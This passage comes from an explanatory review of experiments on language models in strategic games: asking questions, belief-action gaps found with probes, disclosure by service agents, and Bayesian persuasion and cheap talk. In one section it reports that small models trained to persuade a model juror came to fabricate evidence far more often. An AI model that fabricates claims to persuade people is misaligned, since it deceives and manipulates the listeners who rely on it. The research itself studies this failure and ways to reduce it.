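*Battleship* offers a more direct choice between asking and acting. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which one player tries to sink ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board. On each turn, the player can either fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question of a partner who can see the board. The player can take up to 40 shots and ask up to 15 questions.

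One of the strategies they built compares the chance of a hit now with the expected chance after a question. It asks when

γ × p(hit after the answer) > p(hit now),

where γ is slightly below 1 because a hit now is worth a little more than a hit later. They set it to 0.95. If the best available shot has a 50% chance of hitting, and a question would raise this to 60% on average, the left side is 0.57 and the strategy asks. In MindGames, the case for asking first is usually stronger. A missed shot wastes one turn, but a badly chosen fact can lose the game.

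GPT-5 handled this choice well without the added strategy. Like people, it asked roughly eight questions per game, several of them early, and saved some for later. It also played at least as well as the average person. GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout asked 14 or 15 questions, and Llama-4-Scout tended to use all of its questions at the start. Around 15% of GPT-4o's questions and 19% of Llama-4-Scout's could not have given them new information.

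The weaker models asked too many questions in *Battleship*, whereas models in MindGames asked too few. Models in both games also had trouble using the answers. When Grand and colleagues added a program that picked more informative questions, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout barely improved at hitting ships. They improved much more when a program also used the answers to choose their shots. GPT-4o had the same difficulty in MindGames, where asking more questions didn't help it win.

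These tests suggest that the weakness isn't mainly social. Reasoning models also fail to ask about missing numbers, and removing the mental terms from MindGames doesn't seem to have helped. But GPT-5's success in *Battleship* doesn't show that it would do well in the hidden condition, because the rules of *Battleship* present asking as one of two possible moves, much as the menu did for o1-preview. o3 appears to be the newest model with a published score in the ordinary hidden condition, so we don't know whether later models would think to ask before disclosing.

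## From what a model has worked out to what it says

GPT-4o did badly in MindGames even when it had the information it needed, and Llama-2 70B failed to act on its own correct predictions in Rock, Paper, Scissors. But these experiments could only compare a model's statements with its actions.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) also examines the models' internals and describes two separate failures. The *observation-belief gap* is the difference between the true situation and the model's estimate of it, and the *belief-action gap* is the difference between what that estimate would justify and what the model does. A persuader can fail either by misjudging what the target wants or by judging it correctly and then disclosing the wrong facts.

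### Finding an estimate inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts only the probe's weights, until the sums predict something the researchers already know, such as which card an opponent holds. If the probe also gives the right answer for new games, the activations must contain information about the card.

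Sobotka and colleagues applied probes to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B at the moment before each model chose its move. They also asked the models directly for the same information. They used three games:

- In a repeated matrix game, two players choose A or B at the same time and receive points that depend on both choices. The opponent has a fixed strategy, such as playing A 30% of the time, which the model has to infer from past rounds.
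- In a simplified form of poker, three players each hold one of 20 cards and bet for up to three rounds. The model has to infer an opponent's card.
- In The Chameleon, all the players but one know a secret word, and each gives a one-word clue. The model has to infer the word or the identity of the odd one out.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden quantities tested. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had no trained probe and used a cruder comparison between the activations and the model's representations of the candidate words.

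The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because each probe was trained on many games labelled with the right answers, whereas the models had to answer without such training. A probe can also compute part of an answer itself from the model's internal record of the game. To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw history and payoffs. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past moves. But it was no better than chance at identifying which of two described types the opponent was, or at finding the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone). The probe did well above chance at both, so the model must have done some of the computation for these two tasks.

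### Combining inferences and keeping up with evidence

The estimates got worse when the model had to combine inferences. In the easiest version, the prompt gives two possible types of opponent, one that plays A 28% of the time and one that plays it 63% of the time. The model only has to work out which rate better fits the past rounds. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

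In the next version, each type had one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds, so the model had to estimate two frequencies and compare the pair. Accuracy fell below 65%. It stayed low or fell further when the prompt described the types only by their payoffs and the model had to work out how each would play. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, so the linear probe's limits don't explain it.

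Worse estimates didn't always lead to worse moves. When the prompt always included the payoffs, Llama chose the best move 94% of the time in the hardest version, more often than in the easiest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without first deciding what type of opponent it faced. GPT-5 also sometimes produced beliefs that it couldn't answer questions about.

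The models also had trouble keeping their estimates up to date. If the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule says that the odds of the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. In general, after a move a, the change should be

change in log odds = log [P(a | type 2) / P(a | type 1)].

Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between these correct changes and the changes in the probe's estimates. The correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix game and by the third turn of the other two games. In the early rounds of the matrix game, Llama's estimates moved by about the right amount, but later they moved too little. A persuader with this weakness would give too little weight to what the target said late in a conversation.

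### Choosing badly with a good estimate

These are the points a model could win in a matrix game from one of the prompts:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays A | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| Model plays B | 8.5 | 4.2 |

Suppose the model estimates that the opponent plays A 30% of the time. Playing A is then worth 0.3 × 3.7 + 0.7 × 9.1 = 7.48 points on average, while playing B is worth 0.3 × 8.5 + 0.7 × 4.2 = 5.49, so A is the *best response* to the estimate. A would still be the best response if the estimate were 10% or 50%, so the estimate doesn't need to be very accurate.

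If the estimate is right, choosing by coin toss would earn about 6.5 points. A model that played A 60% of the time would earn about 6.7, only a fifth of the way from random to optimal play.

Llama closed 34.4% of that distance over 1,000 such games. With two possible moves, this means it gave the better one a probability of about 67% on average, weighting games by how much was at stake. If it had chosen the best move given the estimate in its own activations, it would have gained 96.2% of the points it missed.

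For all three models, this policy would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The comparison used the probabilities that a model gave to both moves, so even a model that gave the better move a probability of 99% had a little to gain. The 95% figure therefore doesn't mean that the models chose badly in that share of games. The 34.4% figure is a better guide to how much they lost. Sobotka and colleagues report that the models also fell short when judged only by their most likely move.

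Part of the problem was a simple preference for the letter A. When the best response was labeled A, Llama often gave it a probability above 90%. When it was labeled B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favored A when the researchers listed B first. The prompt also required the model to reply with a single letter, so it couldn't write out the multiplication before choosing.

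Sobotka and colleagues next tested whether changing the estimate would change the move. They used *activation steering*, which means adding numbers to a model's activations while it runs to push them in a chosen direction. They used the probe's weights as the direction, which pushed the activations towards those for an opponent with a different strategy. They then checked whether the model's play became more like its play against an opponent who really had that strategy. It did in around 70% of matrix game trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, steering gpt-oss 20B worked no better than chance.

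Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the models' moves much more and reduced Llama's preference for A, but the models didn't consistently earn more points. In SimpleToM, by contrast, reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Mary didn't know about the mould greatly improved its predictions. That reminder may have helped more because it left less to work out, since Mary's next action is obvious once a model takes her ignorance into account. A model that knows the opponent plays A 30% of the time still has to compare two sums to choose its move.

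### Whether the model "believes" what the probe finds

Sobotka and colleagues use "internal belief" to mean the most accurate estimate of a hidden quantity that a linear probe can recover just before the model acts. This isn't belief in the sense used in philosophy or cognitive science, and the definition doesn't assume that the model uses the estimate.

One could object that the probe has found information the model doesn't use, and that something else in the activations controls the move. They reply that this would still be a belief-action gap. A model's later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, as the probe does, so those layers could have used the estimate, and the model played worse because they didn't. They add that comparing payoffs doesn't depend on how the model uses the probe's direction, and that they found the same gap using the estimates the models stated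 in words.

The reply shows that the models had the information they needed to play better, but not that they had formed a view of the opponent and failed to act on it. If the director's wishes were in an email that the hospital manager hadn't opened, we wouldn't say that he knew what she wanted. The problem is worse for the models because the payoff result relies on estimates of the opponent's strategy, and the simple predictor could make those estimates almost as well by counting moves. The probe may have done some of that counting itself.

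The models' stated estimates avoid this problem and are the stronger evidence for a gap. But asking a model for an estimate may lead it to work out something it wouldn't have worked out when choosing a move.

### Larger and more recent models

Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their activations. GPT-5 and Claude could reason in writing before answering, while GPT-5.4 mini could not. The two reasoning models stated more accurate estimates in almost every case and mostly did not prefer particular letters. They even did better with blue and red rounds than without them, presumably because they could use the extra evidence about the opponent. Their updates still drifted away from Bayes' rule, but more slowly.

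The researchers compared payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini. It could have improved its expected payoff by best-responding to its own stated estimates in 8.5% of two-move games and 28.1% of three-move games. So the gap nearly disappeared in the simplest games but returned when a third move was added. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 95% above, which came from probes. We don't know whether GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 act on their estimates, although their lack of letter bias suggests they would do better than Llama.

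There is some direct evidence about reasoning from a task that doesn't involve another agent. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They define the gap as

R = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the chosen action),

where both values depend on the model's estimate of where it is. In the matrix game above, a model that played B would have a gap of 7.48 − 5.49 = 1.99.

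Reasoning cut the average gap in the grid from 0.467 to 0.268. But the probe found the model's exact location in 13% of cases after reasoning, down from 35% before. So reasoning seems to have made the model's actions match its estimate more closely without making the estimate more precise. In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then moved into it.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Okcu and colleagues had to infer from the model's moves how much it valued each position. The inferred values predicted 29% of its moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Still, when the model walks into a wall it has just reported, the cause can't be a failure to understand other minds, and some of the belief-action gap in games may also have a cause that is not specific to reasoning about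 other agents.

### Service agents that leave out what users need

A model that deals with customers also has to decide what to tell them. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that handle shop orders, flight bookings and phone settings for simulated users. The agent can see company rules and records that the user can't. In some runs, the researchers made it write private notes with a "think" tool before each step.

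The notes often made the service worse. With them, GPT-5's completion rate fell from 75% to 70% on the shop tasks and from 51% to 42% on the airline tasks. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4.1, which improved from 44% to 52% on the airline tasks but got worse on the shop tasks.

In one example, a customer asks GPT-4o to cancel a garden hose, but the shop can only cancel whole orders. Without the think tool, GPT-4o explains this and the customer decides to keep the whole order. With the tool, it only asks her to confirm the reason for cancelling, and she does.

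GPT-4o had access to the rule but apparently didn't recognise that the customer needed to know it before deciding. It didn't mention the rule to her or in its private note, where it wrote only that it needed to confirm the details with her. The paper's title suggests instead that the agent had worked out what to say and then failed to say it.

Li and colleagues sort the facts that an agent should volunteer into five categories:

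- *State corrections* put right a user's mistake, such as thinking that an order was cancelled when it was delivered.
- *Options* are the choices available.
- *Constraints* are rules and limits that the user probably doesn't know.
- *Consequences* include the size of a refund and when it will arrive.
- *Proactive retrieval* means looking up useful information that the user didn't ask for, such as the contents of an order.

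To test whether missing facts caused failures, the researchers matched each of 214 failed conversations in which GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1 had used the think tool with a successful conversation without the tool about the same task. They located the agent's last message before the user made a decision that led to the first change in the records. GPT-4.1 listed the categories of information that the successful agent had given at that point and the failed one hadn't. A model then rewrote the failed message to include the missing facts, and the conversation continued from there with the same agent and simulated user.

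They compared this with three other rewrites. One made the message longer without adding facts, another added material from the agent's private notes, and the third used notes from a successful run by an agent with the think tool.

| What the rewrite added | First change to the records corrected | Whole task rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Only more words | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The failed agent's notes | 6.5% | 15.4% |
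| The missing facts | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| A successful agent's notes | 16.4% | 25.6% |

Adding the missing facts corrected the first change about twice as often as adding words, but rescued hardly any more tasks. For DeepSeek-V3.1 in the shop, adding facts rescued fewer tasks than adding words (12% against 26%). Many of the rescues in every row may be due to chance, because replaying a conversation can produce a different ending even if nothing important has changed.

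The failed agents' own notes helped no more than padding, which suggests that, as with the garden hose, the notes usually didn't contain what the user needed. Notes from successful runs helped most, but they may also have contained a better plan. The agent can read the rewritten message too, so some corrections may have happened because it noticed a rule it had overlooked, not because the user made a better decision.

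State corrections and constraints were missing most often, and options least often. An agent can list options without considering what the user believes, but it has to notice a user's mistake to correct it.

Li and colleagues improved results by telling the agents to "disclose as much information as possible" about the records and any changes to them. With the think tool, this instruction raised GPT-4o's overall success from 52% to 58%, about what it scored without the tool or the instruction, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59% to 63%. The instruction works here because the agent and the user have the same goal. In MindGames, the persuader has to choose which facts to reveal, and the same instruction would be useless because telling the target everything guarantees a loss.

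### Making a model consider the listener first

If models don't think enough about how a listener will react, they could be given a prediction of the reaction or made to produce one before speaking. *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) tried the first approach with persuaders that argued about controversial topics. The persuader lists three likely objections, and a separate classifier estimates how strongly the listener agrees with each. The paper measures success by how many percentage points the listener's stated agreement with the persuader's claim moves.

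Most models made little use of this information. It raised GPT-4o's average effect from 10.2 points to 11.7, left DeepSeek R1's almost unchanged at about 11.4, and slightly reduced that of the small model Qwen2.5-3B, from 8.4 to 8.2. After reinforcement learning that rewarded Qwen for changing the listener's mind, its effect was 19.2 points with the information and 14.5 without it. This suggests that Qwen could benefit from an estimate of the listener's views once it had learned how to use one.

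The estimate of this particular listener's views was essential. A version of Qwen trained with only the list of objections moved the listener by 11.9 points, less than the 14.7 points it achieved after ordinary reinforcement learning without the list. Replacing the classifier's estimates with the listener's actual answers made almost no difference.

However, those results are for Qwen2.5-7B, the listener that Qwen trained with. With Llama 3.1 8B as the listener, the trained persuader did slightly worse with the extra information than with ordinary reinforcement learning. With Phi-4, the full system was barely better than untrained Qwen. Qwen may have learned mainly what works on one listener, though Han and colleagues got better results when they trained a small Llama model as the persuader.

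In other methods, the model itself simulates the reaction. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a system from 2023 that writes several candidate messages, simulates how different audiences would react to each, and recommends the best. In Foresee and Act, a method from *Social World Models* (2025), the model drafts an action, predicts one way the situation could develop, and revises the draft.

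The system in *SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) predicts several possible reactions to a proposed remark instead of one. It keeps a set of guesses about what the other people know and want, each with a probability, and predicts their response under each guess. It uses these predictions to improve the remark, then adjusts the probabilities when the real reply arrives. This resembles the hospital manager's calculation when he didn't know the director's values, except that a language model supplies the guesses and predictions.

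Sotopia is a role-playing test in which characters with private goals talk to each other and a language model scores, from 0 to 10, how well each one achieves its goals. On its hard scenarios, SocialDreamer scored 4.49. Foresee and Act, which predicts a single reaction, scored 3.58, only slightly better than the 3.44 for responding directly.

Simulating a conversation before every remark is slow, so Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, did it only during training. For each conversation, a model wrote two descriptions of the speakers' mental states and two possible remarks for each description. The researchers simulated up to four more turns after each remark, kept the descriptions and remarks that led to the best outcomes for both speakers, and trained the model to produce similar ones. These are the goal scores on Sotopia's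 hard scenarios:

| Model | Original | Asked to describe mental states first | Trained on remarks only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.96 | 5.27 | 5.23 | 5.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.26 | 5.86 | 5.70 | 6.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.22 | 4.80 | 4.85 | 5.68 |

Asking for the descriptions helped about as much as training on successful remarks, and doing both helped most. Asking also raised GPT-5 nano's score from 6.24 to 6.67.

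In these tests, though, both speakers used the same method, and the score is the average of how well each did. Hwang and colleagues paired the trained 3B model with ordinary partners of four sizes. It scored higher on its own goal than the untrained model asked for descriptions, but only with two of the four partners. The 7B model did better with three and about the same with the fourth. The training seems to make agreement easier to reach, which is useful in most conversations but isn't the same as getting a target to choose what the persuader wants.

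How far ahead a model looks also affects whether it will ask questions. If the hospital manager imagined only the director's next choice, he would never ask how she felt about speed, because the question alone can't put plan A ahead. To see the value of asking, he has to imagine her answer and what he could say next. Foresee and Act looks only one step ahead, while the simulations by Hwang and colleagues run for up to four more turns, which is long enough to show the benefit of asking a question.

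## Suspicious listeners and unintended readers

A target that takes disclosures at face value, like the rational bot in MindGames, ignores whatever the persuader leaves out. The hospital director did the same when the manager told her that plan A would speed up the work and plan C would reduce public trust. She gave plan B a score of 0 because he had said nothing about it.

Suppose she now asks herself why he told her those two facts and nothing about B. She knows that he wants A, that he knows every effect of every plan, and that he won't lie. If B slowed the staff down or made patients less safe, he would have said so. Each of B's two undisclosed effects must therefore be 0 or +1. If she thinks these values are equally likely, she expects half a point from each effect and scores B at 1, the same as A.

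She can also reason that if B had no effect on speed, the manager would want to tell her, because otherwise she would credit B with half a point. His silence suggests that both effects are +1. She scores B at 2 and chooses it, as she would have with full information. None of his sixteen possible disclosures can now get her to choose A.

### How silence gives the facts away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a general form of this argument in 1981, and economists call the result *unravelling*. In a simple example, an outside auditor has graded plan A from 1 to 5, and the director thinks each grade is equally likely. She knows that the manager has the auditor's report. He can show it to her or withhold it, but he can't alter it, and he wants her to believe that the grade is as high as possible.

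| Grades she thinks he would hide | Her estimate if he says nothing | Further grades he would rather show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

In the first row, she infers nothing from his silence and guesses the average. A manager with a 4 or a 5 would then show the report, so silence must mean a 3 or less. That gives a manager with a 3 a reason to show it, and then a manager with a 2. In the end, only a manager with a 1 stays silent, so she can infer the 1 from his silence.

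The argument depends on the director being sure that the manager has the report. Suppose there is an even chance that the auditor never finished it. The manager can then hide a 1 or a 2, and the director will estimate the grade at about 2.6 when he says nothing, because he may have nothing to show. If the chance of an unfinished report is only 10%, he can hide only a 1, and her estimate after silence falls to 1.7. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes the same pattern in a 1985 model by Ronald Dye, where a sender who is more likely to have information hides less of it.

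Unravelling also fails if the manager can invent a grade, would lose more than he gains by showing the report, or has time to mention only one thing. It works only if the director knows what the manager wants. If the manager might secretly favour B, his silence about B could mean that B's effects are bad.

Finally, she has to draw the inference, and many listeners don't. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight, and others in which they discounted information too heavily. A second informed speaker can protect a listener who doesn't think about omissions. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) mentions a model in which a jury treats the evidence it hears as a random sample, but still reaches the decision it would have made with full information when both sides produce evidence.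 A colleague who wanted plan B could protect the director in the same way.

In each row of the table, the director must think one step further about what the manager expects her to conclude. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can reason this way about what others know. Three AI traders each received private information about a yes-or-no question and traded a security whose value depended on the answer. To price it correctly, they had to infer one another's information from who bought and who sold.

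In the first markets, run with models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the median price implied a probability for the right answer of almost 1 in the two easier versions, 0.73 in a harder one and 0.5 in the hardest, which required more than two steps of reasoning about others. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in the first three versions. In the hardest, they made fewer confident mistakes, but their prices usually stayed near 0.5. Most people also manage no more than two steps in such experiments. A director who stopped after two steps would estimate the manager's hidden grade at 1.5, so the manager could still gain a little by hiding a 1.

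### The prosecutor and the judge

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed in 2011 that a sender can profit from informing a listener who understands its motives, though unravelling might suggest otherwise. The sender can do this if it chooses, before anyone knows the facts, what the listener will find out. In the standard example of their theory, *Bayesian persuasion*, a prosecutor wants to convict everybody and a judge wants to reach the right verdict.

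The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. With no further evidence, he acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly, and the judge knows her choice. If the investigation always found the truth, the judge would convict only the guilty 30%.

She can do better with a less accurate one. Suppose it reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for an innocent one with probability x. After a guilty report, the judge convicts if

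0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x) ≥ 1/2,

which means that x can be at most 3/7. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) calls this kind of condition an obedience constraint, because it ensures that the listener is willing to do what the signal recommends. With x = 3/7, the share of defendants convicted is

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

Out of 100 defendants, the prosecutor's investigation reports "guilty" for the 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this and still convicts everyone reported guilty, because half of them are, which is just enough for him to convict. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) notes that he does so even though he knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

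No honest investigation can lead the judge to convict more than 60 people in 100, because at least half of those he convicts must be guilty and only 30 are. The judge gains nothing from this investigation. He decides 70 cases correctly by convicting the 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones, but he would also have got 70 right by acquitting everyone.

A judge who took the word "guilty" at face value would be much easier to exploit:

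| Investigation | Probability of guilt after a guilty report | Convictions by the careful judge | Convictions by a judge who takes reports at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the truth | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| x = 3/7 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Always reports "guilty" | 30% | 0% | 100% |

The prosecutor's advantage comes from committing in advance. If she could secretly repeat the investigation until she got the result she wanted, the judge would learn nothing from a guilty report. A persuader in MindGames cannot make such a commitment, because it receives a fixed set of facts and then decides which to reveal.

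Bayes' rule also limits how she can change the judge's beliefs. He puts the chance of guilt at 50% after a guilty report and at 0 after an innocent one. His average belief is therefore 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0 = 30%, the same as his starting belief. Her signal changes how often his belief crosses the threshold, but it can't raise his average belief. That makes it hard to interpret experiments that score a persuader by how far it moves a listener on average.

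### Models that imitate the listener

The prosecutor's best investigation depends on how the judge updates his beliefs. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has language models imitate people who update in different ways, including people who move only part of the distance that Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the judge moves 80% of the way. The signal that works best on a judge who follows Bayes' rule would leave this judge only 46% sure of guilt, so he would never convict. The prosecutor would have to make her guilty reports 55% reliable, and she would then win convictions in 54.5% of cases.

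The main evaluation doesn't test whether a model can find such a strategy, because a program reveals the evidence in a fixed order over three rounds. The evidence comes from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A language model plays the court and eventually hears all of it. GPT-5 and other large models could approximate the updating rules they received in the prompt, while small models struggled. Cheng and colleagues also trained small models as persuaders. Those that practised on several kinds of listener shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those that practised only on Bayesian ones, even when the listener was GPT-5 mini. This result compares two ways of training and doesn't measure either against a theoretical optimum.

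In *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), a model works for the sender but doesn't plan disclosures either. The example is a clothing brand that chooses a slogan for a product line and a rule for discounting its products. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 write slogans and estimate what each would lead customers to expect. An ordinary program then calculates the best signal for those expectations.

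Recalculating the signal matters because, as Dütting and colleagues prove, a tiny change in the listener's initial belief can cause a sudden drop in the sender's payoff if the signal stays fixed. If the judge had initially put the probability of guilt at 29% instead of 30%, a guilty report would have raised it to only 48.8%, and the prosecutor's conviction rate would have fallen from 60% to zero. When the sender adjusts the signal, its best payoff changes smoothly.

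### Models as persuaders

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, put models in the sender's role. The sender argued for a claim taken from an online debate or a persuasion dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B gave its opinion on a seven-point scale. Over 475 claims, these were the average shifts towards the sender's position:

| Sender | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
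| DeepSeek R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |

Cheng and You define the sender's best possible gain in theory but don't calculate it for these claims, so we can't tell how close DeepSeek R1 came to it. The scores also depend heavily on the listener. With a single message, DeepSeek R1 moved Mistral 7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama. A listener whose initial opinions were accurate on average, and who fully allowed for the sender's motives, wouldn't shift consistently in one direction. The scores therefore probably measure general persuasiveness more than skill at designing signals.

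*Information Bargaining* (2025) screened five models on 62 persuasion settings with known theoretical results before running further experiments. Only the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 gave answers that correlated closely enough with the theory to pass. Both were among the models that did well in the revealed condition of MindGames, where they also had all the information they needed.

A sender that learns only from the listener's reactions may stop relying on true facts. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small Qwen3 models as Old Bailey prosecutors, rewarding them almost entirely for how far they moved a model juror towards conviction. Their instructions allowed only evidence from the trial. With a juror that started at 10%, training raised the average shift from 49 percentage points to 86 for the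 4-billion-parameter model and from 37 to 86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

The juror therefore ended at about 96% on average. If 10% had been an accurate starting belief for these trials, a juror who understood how the prosecutor chose its words could not have moved so far. Either the starting figure was wrong or the juror was too credulous, and the fabrications suggest that credulity was at least part of the cause. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones. The models also became worse at recognising that their fabrications were false, so not every fabrication was a deliberate lie. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable methods, some training on honest examples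 and a penalty for dishonest ones.

### Models in a game with a known answer

The clearest theoretical comparison is *cheap talk*, in which messages don't directly affect either side's payoff and the listener can't check them. Suppose a manager knows what share of a fund his department needs, and any share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The director wants to grant exactly that share, but the manager wants 12 percentage points more. If she believed any figure he named, he would overstate the need by 12 points.

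Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much such a sender can credibly communicate. In the most informative equilibrium, the manager says only whether his need is below or above 26%, and the director grants the middle of that range, either 13% or 63%. A manager who needs exactly 26% wants 38%, which is 25 points from both grants, so he is indifferent between the messages. If he needs less, he prefers the smaller grant, and if he needs more, he prefers the larger one, so he tells the truth either way.

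More generally, if the sender wants b more than the listener does, each range is longer than the one before it by 4b. The largest possible number of ranges is

N = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With b = 0.12 this gives 2, and with b = 0.01 it gives 7. So the closer their interests are, the more precise the manager can be.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the sender's role in this game. They measured how much a listener could learn from the messages, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The last column averages seven models, because Llama 3.3 70B too often ignored the required format:

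| Extra amount the sender wants (b) | Ranges in the equilibrium | Information in the equilibrium | Information the models gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium predicts. They nearly always took the true number, added the extra amount their payoff favoured and announced the total. A listener who knows the sender's motive can subtract the extra amount and recover the true number. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made hardly any difference. In laboratory versions of the game, people also reveal more than the theory predicts.

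We can't conclude from this that the models played badly. The manager's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the amount he wants. If the director can work out the true need, the manager always gets 12 points too little, for a loss of 0.12² = 0.0144. In the equilibrium, his average loss is about 0.050, more than three times as much, because the grants are imprecise. The equilibrium is stable when both players respond to each other, but it isn't the manager's best reply to a director who has already learned to decode his messages.

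A director who took figures at face value would have granted exactly what the manager asked for, so the models' strategy would have worked on her. The models may therefore have been planning for a naive listener, or they may just have been stating what the manager wanted.

Some of the models could apparently work out the equilibrium when prompted. Once the researchers told them how many ranges the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84–99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65–80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 in 20–64%. The four models that don't reason at length almost never did. When the researchers gave an impossibly high number of ranges, Gemini ignored it and stated a range from the true equilibrium in 9–35% of messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, so it may have been reproducing a familiar formula instead of working out the answer. Hasani Balyani and colleagues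 conclude that the reasoning models were able to work out the equilibrium but weren't inclined to, in a game where doing so wouldn't have benefited them.

### A clue for some players and not for others

So far the sender has had one listener. Grace had two when she announced free T-shirts to send Harold to the food truck without sending Luke. The Chameleon, the party game with one-word clues about a secret word, poses the same kind of problem, and it requires no lies. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had language models play it. (The same three researchers later looked for the players' estimates inside the models.)

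In these games, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one but don't know which player is the chameleon, who hasn't been told the word. The players give clues in turn and then vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if they pick someone else, or if they pick it and it guesses the secret word. A player who knows the word must therefore give a clue that shows this to the other two who know it without revealing the word to the chameleon.

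The three could ignore their knowledge altogether, say nothing informative and agree to vote for whoever speaks first. They would catch the chameleon in one game out of four, and it would then fail to guess the word 15 times out of 16, so they would win 1/4 × 15/16, or about 23%. These are the results of 100 games in which all four players were copies of the same model:

| Model | Informed players won | Chameleon caught | Caught chameleon guessed the word |
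|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 58% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 57% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 66% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 44% | 86% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 38% | 71% |

Every model did worse than players who gave no information. They were fairly good at recognising one another, but their clues gave away the secret word. In games between copies of GPT-4.1, the first informed player's clue alone let the chameleon guess the word about 85% of the time.

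Better play is possible, at least in theory. Karabag and colleagues describe a strategy in which each clue rules out some of the words and leaves the rest equally likely. With four players and 15 words, their formula guarantees that the informed players win at least a third of games. But the strategy requires players to agree beforehand on which words each clue rules out, and players who have just met have no such agreement. The 23% strategy also requires some agreement, if only about how to vote.

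GPT-5 lost every game partly because it was also the best guesser. When the other models faced a GPT-5 chameleon, they won between 1% and 6% of games. Given this skill, it is odd that GPT-5 gave such revealing clues, since it could have checked what it would guess from each one. Instructions to be cryptic barely helped the two models that received them. With Llama, the caught chameleon's success rate fell from 86% to 68%, but the informed players also caught it half as often, so their win rate rose only from 6% to 7%. Steering the models' activations towards concealment worked somewhat better, raising the win rate to 11% for Llama and from 11% to 18% for Qwen.

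### Usefulness and leakage

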